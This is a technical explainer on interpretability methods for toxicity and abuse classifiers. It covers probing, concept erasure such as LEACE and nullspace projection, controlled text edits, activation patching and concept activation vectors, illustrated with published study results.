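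| Condition | Strings that receive a *c* |
|---|---|
| Noise | A random half of all strings |
| Uncorrelated | First strings that begin with *a* |
| Partial | First and second strings that begin with *a* |
| Full | Both strings, whenever the second follows from the first |

The probe detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance in all four conditions. In the noise condition, the *c* varies but is unrelated to the right answer, so a model that relied on it would make more mistakes. Networks with fewer units performed equally well but encoded less about the *c*, which suggests that large models keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

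Current models can encode much more information than a task requires. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. Probes recovered most properties of the scene almost perfectly from the models' hidden layers, including the colours of objects not mentioned in the question. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, probes are suitable for showing that a model encodes a feature, comparing layers and generating hypotheses, but not for claiming that the model uses the feature. The review recommends following up with an intervention.

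### Erasing a direction

One such intervention is to erase the feature from the embedding and rerun the classifier head. Suppose a linear probe predicts whether a message's capital ratio is above the median, and *w* is its weight vector, scaled to length 1. The analyst multiplies every embedding *x* by

P = I − *ww*ᵀ

which gives P*x* = *x* − (*w*·*x*)*w*. The product *w*·P*x* is then 0 for every message, so this probe can no longer tell messages apart. Another combination of dimensions may still predict the feature, so the analyst trains a new probe on the altered embeddings, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats the best constant guess. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection.

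If the head is linear with weights *v*, removing the probe's unit direction *w* changes a message's score by −(*v*·*w*)(*w*·*x*). The change therefore depends on how closely *v* aligns with *w*. If the two are perpendicular, the score stays the same, however accurate the probe was.

Removing any directions can damage a model, so the analyst also removes the same number of random directions and compares the results. This baseline is easy to exceed when only a few directions are removed. In 1,024 dimensions, the squared overlap between a random direction and the head's weights averages 1/1,024 of the maximum. Almost any direction connected with abuse will have a bigger effect, including one that encodes a proxy.

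### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative projection to find out which grammatical features the language model BERT uses to predict words. They erased each feature from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the word was visible in the input, so the unaltered model was right about 94 percent of the time.

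| Erased feature | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, feature erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
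| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases quite accurately (guessing would score about 59 percent), yet erasing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six features, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance (a rank correlation of 0.085, *p* = 0.871). This is weak evidence because with six features a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The two phrase features are more convincing examples of encoded information that goes unused at this point in the model, but that result depends on the task. When the model had to predict hidden words, erasing the phrase features lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while random removal lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4.

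Erasing grammatical relations had the largest effect in the table, lowering accuracy by 87 points, but this effect is also the hardest to interpret because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors lowered accuracy by 82 points. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels for the erased feature and retrained the layers that follow the erasure. If the erasure had removed only that feature, accuracy should have recovered. It returned to at least 92.7 percent for the other five features but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other useful information.

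*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these tests with the original method and two that change the embeddings less. Mean projection removes one direction per category, from the average embedding of all other words to the average embedding of words in that category. LEACE removes equally few directions but chooses the edit that changes the embeddings least. In each cell, the first figure is word accuracy after erasing the feature, and the second is word accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead.

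| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With iterative projection, random removal did more damage than erasing the feature in two of the three cases, so there is no evidence that the model uses those two features. With the gentler methods, erasing the feature always did more damage than random removal, but the estimated importance of grammatical relations fell from 85 points to 7. Estimates of how much a classifier relies on a feature therefore depend partly on the erasure method.

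### Erasure in one step

*LEACE* (2023) starts from a proof about when linear erasure succeeds. No linear classifier can predict a category better than a constant guess if and only if every category has the same average embedding. Equivalently, no dimension of the embedding may have any covariance with the category. The smallest edit that achieves this is

r(*x*) = *x* − W⁺QW(*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average embedding. W rescales the embedding so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Q keeps only the part that covaries with the feature, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

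The same formula works for numeric features such as the capital ratio, although the guarantee then covers only least-squares regression. For a single feature it reduces to

r(*x*) = *x* − *c* (*β*·(*x* − *μ*)) / (*β*·*c*)

Here *c* lists the covariance of each dimension with the feature, and *β* holds the weights of an ordinary regression that predicts the feature. An orthogonal projection measures and subtracts the feature with the same vector, whereas LEACE measures it with *β* and subtracts along *c*, so one step is enough. In a repeat of amnesic probing with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions of BERT's embedding, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left some information a linear probe could find.

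The guarantee covers only linear probes, and only on the messages used to compute the averages. A linear probe fitted to those messages will fail by construction, so the analyst has to check the erasure on new ones. A head that is a small neural network, as in LionGuard 2, or an SVM with a curved boundary may still be able to use the feature after a perfect linear erasure.

Researchers have since extended erasure to guard against nonlinear probes. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) trains an encoder to reduce a general measure of dependence between the embedding and the unwanted feature, while preserving the embedding's dependence on the main task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offered limited guarantees of complete erasure. Its method splits an embedding into the feature's value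 and a code that is independent of it, then reconstructs the embedding from the two. An analyst could therefore change the feature's value in a message's embedding instead of only deleting the feature.

A more thorough eraser can make this test worse in one respect, because it can remove more information about correlated features. If swearing predicts capitals, for example, an eraser that removes everything predictive of capitals will also remove information about swearing.

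### Probes that pick up proxies

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that a probe can use a proxy even when the proxy is unnecessary. For example, an embedding might consist of two numbers, the first measuring capitals and the second hostile wording, both centred on zero. The two messages closest to the boundary between "many capitals" and "few capitals" are at (1, 0.75) and (−1, −0.75). The first number alone separates them perfectly, with each message at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But an SVM maximises this distance, and weights of (0.8, 0.6) increase it to 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 1.25. The SVM therefore gives weight to hostile wording, even though this doesn't make its predictions more accurate.

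Erasing this probe's direction has the following effect:

| Embedding | Meaning | After P = I − *ww*ᵀ with *w* = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Capitals only | (0.36, −0.48) |
| (0, 1) | Hostile wording only | (−0.48, 0.64) |

The projection removes only part of the capitals feature, which falls from 1 to 0.36, and it also damages the measure of hostile wording. Suppose the head uses only the second number and so ignores capitals. After the projection, its response to hostile wording falls from 1 to 0.64, and it gives a score of −0.48 to a message with capitals and no hostility. The analyst sees the scores change and wrongly concludes that the head had used capitals. A second projection would not help, because all the embeddings now lie on a single line and removing one more direction would leave nothing.

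Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained models. They trained classifiers on examples in which a given feature never varied, so that the classifiers should not use it, then applied iterative projection to erase the feature. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the erased feature was the presence of negation words such as "never". The other two worked on tweets. One detected mentions of other users, with the author's gender erased, and the other detected sentiment, with the author's race erased. On the sentence task, the classifier guessed at random after erasure whenever the feature and the label were correlated in the data used for erasure. On both sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

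Training on a constant feature has the same limitation as Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, because it does not penalise use of the feature. A fourth dataset allowed a direct check, because the feature to erase was sentence length, which the researchers could change in the text. The task was to detect number words such as "fifteen". When length and label agreed in 80 percent of examples, changing the length after 27 rounds shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure began. The procedure had therefore made the classifier more dependent on length.

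Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the feature. For capitals, this could be a classifier built on a language model that lower-cases its input. If erasing the capital ratio from its embedding changes the abuse scores, the change must come from proxies or general damage to the embedding. The analyst can then compare this change with the change in a classifier that does receive capitals.

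### Why exact erasure does not remove the problem

LEACE avoids the partial removal in the example above but not the effect on proxies. Suppose capitals and hostile wording each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Erasing capitals with LEACE turns (1, 0) into (0, −0.5) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The capitals value is now always 0. LEACE must also remove the covariance between capitals and the other dimension, so it subtracts half of the capitals value from the hostile-wording value. A head that uses only hostile wording now gives lower scores to messages in capitals, and the analyst again sees an effect of a feature that the head never used.

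The capitals have not quite disappeared either. Among messages with equally hostile wording, the second number falls by 0.5 for each unit of capitals, so anyone who knows how hostile the wording was can still recover them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable whenever a yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no label are associated. The reason is short. In the invented moderation data used earlier for the added-feature test, 60 percent of messages in capitals were abusive, compared with 21 percent of the others. Suppose an eraser makes the average embedding the same with and without capitals among abusive messages, and likewise among non-abusive ones. Over all messages, the average embedding of those in capitals still differs from the average of the rest by

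(0.60 − 0.21) × (average for abusive messages − average for non-abusive messages)

This is zero only if the abusive and non-abusive averages are equal, in which case a linear classifier can no longer detect abuse. Erasing capitals over the whole dataset therefore either removes the linear signal for abuse or leaves capitals detectable within at least one of the two classes.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents its method as fully erasing a concept linearly while keeping information about the task, but the method has the same limit. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise found that a feature could be hard to predict overall and still be readable within each class.

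The alternative from He and colleagues removes the differences within each class and leaves the association between feature and label alone. They tested it on images, including chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. The method recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier of the diagnosis had lost under LEACE, while the tube was about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as after LEACE. For moderation, the equivalent would be to erase the capital ratio separately among abusive and non-abusive messages. This holds the label fixed but not the wording. If abusive messages in capitals also contain more insults than other abusive messages, the eraser would remove information about insults too.

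An unchanged score can also mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a model may hold the same information in several places, or compute it again after the erasure. If an analyst erases information about capitals from a middle layer, later layers may recover it from neighbouring words. Erasing it from the final embedding prevents this recovery, although a nonlinear head may still use a copy that a linear eraser left behind.

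### Editing the message or the graph

Researchers developed erasure largely for features such as gender or grammar, which are hard to change in a text without changing much else. Engineered features are often easier to change. Without a probe or access to the embedding, an analyst can lower-case a message, shorten stretched words or remove a link from a conversation graph, then recompute the features and rerun the whole classifier.

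Editing texts can separate the effects of features that occur together in real data. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that existing toxicity classifiers gave high scores to some Spanish, Portuguese and French texts that had many capital letters and characters garbled by scanning. The scores alone do not show whether the classifiers responded to the language, the capitals or the garbled characters. Rescoring the texts after lower-casing them, correcting the characters, or doing both would show how much each feature contributes to the scores.

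Editing a message rarely changes just one feature. The invented message "nooooon STOP" has 12 characters, four of them capitals. Shortening the run of five letters to two gives "noon STOP", which has nine characters. This also raises the capital ratio from 0.33 to 0.44 without changing any capitals, shortens the longest word from seven letters to four, and turns a stretched "non" into the English word "noon". Any of these changes could explain a change in the classifier's score.

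Matched edits help narrow down the cause of a change in score. The analyst can delete three characters from a stretched word in one copy of a message and from a harmless word in another. Both edits have the same effect on length and the capital ratio, so any difference between the two scores must come from something else. The analyst can also put harmless messages into capitals to help separate the effect of shouting from the effect of how a language model splits capitalised words into pieces. If "BONNE ANNÉE" ("happy new year") scores much higher than "bonne année", the classifier responds to capitals even without hostile wording, though the change in pieces may still be the reason. It is useful to test both adding and removing capitals, because a message that already has a very high score may barely respond to more of them.

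Editing a graph requires the same care. In Ana's five-person chat, an analyst might delete the link between Ben and Chloé to lower coreness, but this would also change several other measures. The analyst could instead replace the links Ana–Ben and Dev–Eli with Ben–Dev and Ana–Eli, which leaves everyone with as many contacts as before.

| Measure | Original chat | Ben–Chloé deleted | Links swapped |
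|---|---|---|---|
| Linked pairs | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Average degree | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Average coreness | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Average closeness | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Reciprocity | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The swap rules out degree and reciprocity as explanations for a change in the score, but not closeness. (Reciprocity stays the same because Ben and Dev now write to each other, as Ana and Ben did.) The analyst would therefore need other swaps that change closeness and coreness by different amounts. Editing a graph may also create one that no chat could produce. Papegnies and colleagues' method links the author of each message to everyone else in the window, so deleting a single link can create a pattern absent from the classifier's training data. Editing the message log and rebuilding the graph from it would avoid this problem, but it would change more links at once.

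### Experiments on toxicity scores

*How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) reports that adding "#Juden" ("Jews") to the end of 679 texts raised an automated toxicity scorer's identity attack scores by 0.20 on average, while adding "#Israel" raised them by 0.13. Scores for texts of more than 2,000 characters hardly changed. Both hashtags add a "#" and their lengths differ by only one character, so the 0.07 gap between their effects probably comes from the words themselves.

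A much larger experiment, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), counted "you", "your" and similar words in 1.25 million comments from news sites that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, flagged 12 percent of the non-toxic comments with no such words and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent, respectively. This is only a correlation, and people who address someone directly may also be ruder or more argumentative.

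To test the cause, Yue and Vance replaced "you" and its related forms with the matching forms of "they", and had the model label the original and edited comments together in random order. They repeated this with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table gives the percentage of comments flagged before and after each edit. The replies are at least two levels down in a thread.

| Edit | Comments | Haiku | Sonnet |
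|---|---|---|---|
| "You" to "they" | Non-toxic replies | 28.4 → 19.5 | 33.6 → 21.9 |
| "You" to "they" | Non-toxic opening comments | 22.7 → 19.9 | 21.9 → 18.1 |
| "You" to "they" | Toxic comments | 74.0 → 65.1 | 78.8 → 70.2 |
| "They" to "you" | Non-toxic replies | 9.8 → 14.6 | 13.8 → 20.1 |
| "They" to "you" | Non-toxic opening comments | 17.0 → 22.1 | 17.6 → 23.6 |

Replacing words by rule can produce awkward sentences, and the awkwardness itself might change the labels. Yue and Vance therefore had Sonnet paraphrase comments in two versions with the same meaning and tone, one that kept "you" and one that used the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7 percent of the non-toxic replies in the "you" version and 18.1 percent in the third-person version, almost the same difference as with the rule. Together with the reverse edit, this result is strong evidence that both models use second-person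 address when they judge toxicity.

The edits also show that the correlation overstated the effect of second-person words. Haiku's flag rate was 39 points higher for non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words than for those with none. Rewriting all the second-person words in the former group lowered its flag rate by only 12 points. The remaining difference probably comes from other things these comments have in common.

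Seven conventional toxicity classifiers, each tested at two thresholds, responded far less to the same edit. Adding "you" changed their flag rates by between −0.6 and 2.7 points. One of them, Detoxify, flagged 8.4 percent of non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words and 2.6 percent of those with none, so it showed a similar correlation, but the word itself had a much smaller effect.

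Haiku could not directly use reply depth, an engineered feature, because it was given each comment without the rest of its thread. Yet the share of comments it flagged rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth, while crowd-rated toxicity fell by 0.12. Deeper replies address someone more often, and rewriting "you" throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments removed two thirds of the gap between the two trends. Depth correlated with Haiku's decisions largely because the word "you" served as a proxy for depth.

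The outcome changed when Haiku also saw the comment being replied to. Comparing only comments with the same number of second-person words still removed most of the rise in false flags with depth. But in exchanges that contained such words, rewriting them in both comments removed only 25 percent of the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's. Holding a feature constant in a statistical comparison also holds constant whatever accompanies it, such as a disagreement between two people. Editing the words leaves the disagreement in place, so it better tests whether the words themselves matter. HateCheck, a collection of test messages for hate-speech classifiers, also relies on small controlled differences in wording.

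### Tracing an edit through the embedding

An edited message can also show whether a probe found the direction that the classifier uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a technique called activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one input to another. For capitals, let *x* be the embedding of the original message and *x*′ the embedding of its lower-case version. The analyst changes *x* only along the probe's direction, so that it matches *x*′ there:

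*x* + (*w*·*x*′ − *w*·*x*)*w*

Suppose the original message scores 0.60 and the lower-case version 0.35. If the patched embedding scores 0.40, changing the probe's direction alone reproduces 0.20 of the 0.25 drop, so that direction accounts for most of the head's response to lower-casing. If it scores 0.58, the head responds to lower-casing mainly through other directions, perhaps because the lower-case words split into different tokens.

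Patching inserts a value from a real message, whereas erasure gives every message the same value along the direction, so patching is less likely to produce an embedding unlike any the head has processed. Patching can still give a misleading result if the probe's direction includes a proxy. For example, if *w* = (0.8, 0.6) and an edit that changes only capitals moves the embedding from (1, 0) to (0, 0), the patched embedding is (0.36, −0.48). A head that uses only hostile wording scores both the original and the lower-case message 0, but scores the patched embedding −0.48. Comparing these scores reveals the error, because the full change has no effect on the score but the partial change does.

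## Measuring a toxicity classifier's sensitivity to a concept

An analyst can test a classifier's sensitivity to capital letters by converting a message to lower case and rescoring it. There is no equivalent edit for negative sentiment, because no fixed rule can identify it in a message, but a list of negative words provides many examples. With concept activation vectors, the analyst embeds these examples, computes a concept direction from them, and checks whether a small step in that direction raises the classifier's score.

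Kim and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in 2018, using the example of whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". Isar Nejadgholi and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada adapted it to abusive language in three studies from 2022 and 2023. All the classifiers they tested were built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

### From a word list to a score

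Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, began with a lexicon of words that people had rated from negative to positive. They chose 100 common adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment and put each adjective into the template "They are ___." The classifier's own RoBERTa model then turned each sentence into an embedding *r*. Averaging 50 randomly chosen embeddings from one level gives a concept direction:

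*v* = (1/50) Σ *r*ⱼ

The next step needs ordinary texts as inputs, here 1,000 random tweets. Let *e* be the embedding of one tweet and *h*(*e*) its logit, the raw score for a label such as Toxicity before the classifier converts it to a probability. The sensitivity of the label to the concept at that tweet is the derivative of the logit along *v*:

S(*e*) = lim(ε→0) [*h*(*e* + ε*v*) − *h*(*e*)] / ε = ∇*h*(*e*)·*v*

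The gradient ∇*h*(*e*) lists how fast the logit rises with each dimension of the embedding. Two scores summarise the derivatives over all *n* inputs:

direction score = (number of inputs with S(*e*) > 0) / *n*

magnitude score = (sum of the positive values of S(*e*)) / *n*

If the derivatives for five tweets are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, the direction score is 3/5, or 0.6, and the magnitude score is 0.7/5, or 0.14. Kim and colleagues introduced the direction score, and the Canadian team added the magnitude score in 2023.

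The researchers repeated the calculation for 100 random selections of 50 sentences, giving 100 direction scores per concept. They also computed scores for a random concept, made from unrelated tweets, and used a *t*-test to compare the two sets. A concept counts as important to a label only if its scores differ significantly from the random concept's.

Kim and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to separate the concept examples from random ones and used its weights as the direction. The Canadian team tried this in their first study but found that the results were not reproducible because they depended so heavily on the choice of random texts. They therefore used averages in both 2022 studies, then returned to trained classifiers in 2023.

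### Sentiment with and without an identity term

The sentiment study tested a Detoxify model that its developer, Unitary, had trained on about 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. These are the average direction scores:

| Label | Very negative | Negative | Neutral to very positive | Profane word | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
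| Insult | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Obscene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sexual Explicit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Identity Attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Threat | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show control concepts, and both came out as the researchers expected. The zeros for Identity Attack also make sense, since "They are terrible" does not name a group.

When the researchers replaced "They" with an identity term, Identity Attack became sensitive to negative and very negative words for most groups, as it should. But neutral adjectives produced high scores for Toxicity and Insult with every group except women and disabled people. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the scores stayed high even with positive adjectives. Sexual Explicit responded to "gay people" at every level of sentiment. For disabled people, the classifier made the opposite error and did not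 respond even to very negative descriptions. With "These things" as the subject, it was not sensitive to any level of sentiment.

Unitary trained this model to reduce bias against comments that mention identity groups. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that a classifier can score well on fairness measures based on its outputs while still treating the same sentiment differently for different groups.

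### Do the directions match real sentences?

A small step in embedding space may not correspond to any change a person could make to a message. To check this, the researchers appended their "They are ___." sentences to random tweets and rescored them. Very negative sentences raised the average probability of Toxicity by 0.22 and negative ones by 0.12, while neutral and positive ones changed it by 0.01 at most. Every combination of label and concept with a high direction score also showed a clear rise in probability.

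This is good evidence for the "They are" results, although the direction score does not reliably indicate the size of the effect. Negative words had a direction score of 0.77 for Insult and raised its probability by 0.10. Their score for Toxicity was lower, at 0.47, but they raised its probability by 0.12. The researchers also infer that a sentence such as "Black people are wonderful" makes a text more likely to be labelled toxic. Appending that sentence to tweets would test the claim directly.

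Although appending sentences changes the classifier's actual input, the researchers argue that the derivative is still useful because it distinguishes a coherent concept from a mixture. They combined the very negative and very positive sentences into one concept, which raised the probability of Toxicity by 0.11, nearly as much as the negative sentences alone did. But the combined concept's direction score was only 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the negative sentences.

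A simpler explanation for this difference is that the derivative along an average of two directions is the average of the two derivatives. If very positive sentences lower the logit by more than very negative ones raise it, the mixture's derivative is negative. Changes in probability do not cancel in the same way, because an ordinary tweet's probability of Toxicity is usually already close to 0, so a compliment can hardly lower it. The probability changed by 0.22 for very negative sentences and by −0.01 for very positive ones. The average of these changes, 0.105, is about what the mixture produced.

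### What a score of 0 means

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out that a consistently negative derivative also gives a direction score of 0, and that a neutral concept should score about 0.5. A score of 0 is therefore easy to misread as "no effect". In the sentiment study, however, even the random tweets scored 0, so moving towards an average tweet must almost always have failed to raise the logit.

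The likely reason is that the researchers averaged the concept examples without subtracting the average of ordinary texts, so each direction includes whatever all texts' embeddings have in common. Suppose this shared part contributes −1 to the derivative for some tweet. If very negative wording adds 1.5, the total is 0.5 and the tweet counts towards the score. If mildly negative wording adds 0.8, the total is −0.2 and the tweet doesn't count, even though the wording raises the logit relative to ordinary text. The zeros in the table therefore show only that a concept's effect did not exceed a certain level, not that it had no effect.

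### Unintended content in templates

Besides expressing negative sentiment, "They are terrible" differs from an ordinary tweet because it is short, uses the present tense, and makes a general statement about several people or things. The neutral and positive sentences share these other features and scored 0, so the template alone cannot explain the high scores. Generated sentences also avoid much of the unrelated content found in real examples, such as particular topics or events.

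The control does not show which property of the adjectives matters. Many very negative adjectives that describe people are insults, and a learned direction can pick up insults as a proxy for sentiment. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that concept directions can be entangled with related concepts, and that directions from different layers can give conflicting results. Another control could compare insulting adjectives with equally negative ones that are not insults, such as "bereaved" or "homeless". The researchers also note that they tested only one grammatical construction, so "I hate how terrible they are" might give different results.

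### Three classifiers and HateCheck

A classifier should usually respond to negative emotion words, since they are common in abuse, but it should not flag every message that contains one. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if the label applies whenever the concept is present. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested how far three classifiers wrongly treated negative emotion as sufficient for abuse. The classifiers were "Civil", the Detoxify model from the sentiment study; "Jigsaw", trained on Wikipedia and Civil Comments data; and "TweetEval", trained on tweets.

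Their baseline came from HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. HateCheck sorts its messages by the ability they test, and the researchers used two sets of 140 messages each. The hateful messages describe a protected group in very negative terms, as in "[group] are disgusting". The non-hateful messages object to such statements, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". A classifier that treats the negative description as enough to flag a message flags both sets.

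For each classifier, the researchers plotted accuracy against the decision threshold from 0 to 1, measured the area under the curve and subtracted it from 1. With equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful messages, this false-sufficiency score simplifies to

½ × [1 − (average probability for hateful messages − average probability for non-hateful messages)]

A score of 0.50 therefore means that the two averages are equal. Scores of 0.41 and 0.40 correspond to gaps of 0.18 and 0.20. The score alone cannot distinguish a classifier that flags everything from one that flags nothing, so the researchers also examined the probabilities. All three classifiers gave high probabilities to most messages of both kinds.

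The concept scores use the template "[group] are ___.", filled with 368 words for disgust and anger. The table gives each score with the value for random concepts in brackets.

| Classifier | False sufficiency | Direction score | Magnitude score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

The magnitude scores rank the classifiers in the same order as HateCheck, but the direction scores tie Jigsaw with TweetEval and put Civil lowest. The agreement on magnitude shows only that both measures separate TweetEval from the other two, because Civil and Jigsaw differ by just 0.01 on each. If each HateCheck template appears once for each of seven groups, the 140 messages of each kind come from only 20 templates, too few to separate two such similar classifiers.

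A second test supports this reading. The researchers wrote a challenge set about groups such as teachers and football players, with 40 abusive and 40 non-abusive sentences for each of four emotions. Each cell below shows the false-sufficiency score followed by the magnitude score.

| Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.01 |
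| Jigsaw | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

TweetEval again has the highest value on both measures. But for all four emotions, Civil scores higher than Jigsaw on the challenge set and lower on magnitude. The measures also differ in which emotion ranks highest. For both Civil and Jigsaw, disgust has the highest magnitude but the lowest false sufficiency.

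Some disagreement between the two measures is unavoidable, because the magnitude score measures how strongly a classifier responds to a concept, whereas sufficiency depends on whether context can override that response. Suppose a classifier's logit rises by 5 when a message contains a negative description, but falls by 5 when the message also objects to that description. The classifier would handle the HateCheck pairs well, but its magnitude score could still be high because few random tweets contain such objections. Nejadgholi and colleagues say that their metrics are suitable only for comparing classifiers and that a low value doesn't show that a classifier is free of the problem.

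Magnitude scores are hard to compare across classifiers because doubling all of a classifier's logits doubles its score without changing any decision at a probability threshold of 0.5. The score also depends on the length of the direction *v*. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which applies the method to automated language tests, rescales each direction by the average length of the model's activation vectors to make magnitudes comparable.

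The results for Civil also show how much the method's details matter. In the sentiment study, very negative words had a direction score of 0.87 for this model's Toxicity label. In 2023, the four emotions scored between 0.19 and 0.48 on the same model, and none differed significantly from random concepts. The two tests used different word lists and computed the direction differently.

### Degree of explicitness and the choice of training data

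The team's first study, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko's *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), was about anti-Asian abuse during the COVID-19 pandemic. Explicit abuse contains insults or profanity that a reader can recognise without knowing about the pandemic. Implicit abuse is less direct, as in "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

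A classifier trained on older Wikipedia comments had an F-measure of 69 on a dataset of mostly explicit pandemic abuse but only 27 on a mostly implicit one. Its direction scores fit this pattern, at 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse and 0.00 for implicit examples from the second dataset. A classifier trained on that second dataset had direction scores of 0.90 for the explicit abuse and 0.87 for the implicit examples.

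The researchers then turned the direction score into a measure for single messages, the degree of explicitness. They average the embeddings of two explicitly abusive examples and the new message:

*v*_new = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*_new) / 3

They compute the direction score for *v*_new, repeat this with other pairs of explicit examples, and take the mean. An explicitly abusive message leaves the score close to 1, while an implicit one tends to lower it. For example, suppose an input's derivatives along the two explicit examples are both 0.6. If its derivative along the new message is 0.5, the average of the three stays positive, but if it is −1.5, the average falls to −0.1 and the input no longer counts toward the score.

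A low value means that the classifier doesn't associate a message with abuse. Harmless messages can also have low values, so a low value alone doesn't identify implicit abuse. Among messages already known to be abusive, however, the measure separated implicit from explicit ones better than the classifier's confidence did.

To update the Wikipedia classifier, the researchers selected the messages with the lowest degree of explicitness from 16,000 labelled tweets and added them to the training data. They compared this with selecting the messages the classifier was least confident about. The table gives F-measures for the best version of each approach.

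| Added training data | Mostly implicit | Mostly explicit | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69 | 82 |
| 3,000 with lowest explicitness | 61 | 73 | 82 |
| 4,000 with lowest confidence | 54 | 71 | 79 |
| All 16,000 | 58 | 72 | 78 |

Selecting by explicitness gave the best results with the fewest added tweets, and it did not reduce performance on Wikipedia comments. The advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers chose the best sizes using the mostly implicit test set. With 5,000 added tweets, the two selection methods performed about equally on that set. A random sample of 3,000 tweets would have been a useful third comparison, since any 3,000 would have added pandemic vocabulary to the training data.

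### Linear heads

The direction score carries little information when the classifier head is linear. If *h*(*e*) = *w*·*e* + *b*, the gradient is *w* for every input, so S(*e*) = *w*·*v* for every message. Either every input then counts toward the score for a given direction or none does. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *E-TCAV*: the score is always 1 or 0.

An analyst who averages over many directions can easily miss this. With a linear head, an average of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the directions had a positive product with *w*. It is not a percentage of messages. For a linear SVM on a frozen embedding, it is simpler to report *w*·*v* for each direction and leave out the tweets.

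RoBERTa's standard head includes a nonlinear step, so scores between 0 and 1 are possible. The 0.87 for Toxicity reflects differences between tweets. But the 2023 results suggest that the heads were often close to linear along random directions. Those directions had average scores of 0.5 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If every direction had scored exactly 0 or 1, the standard deviations would have been 0.50 and 0.46.

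### Unstable scores

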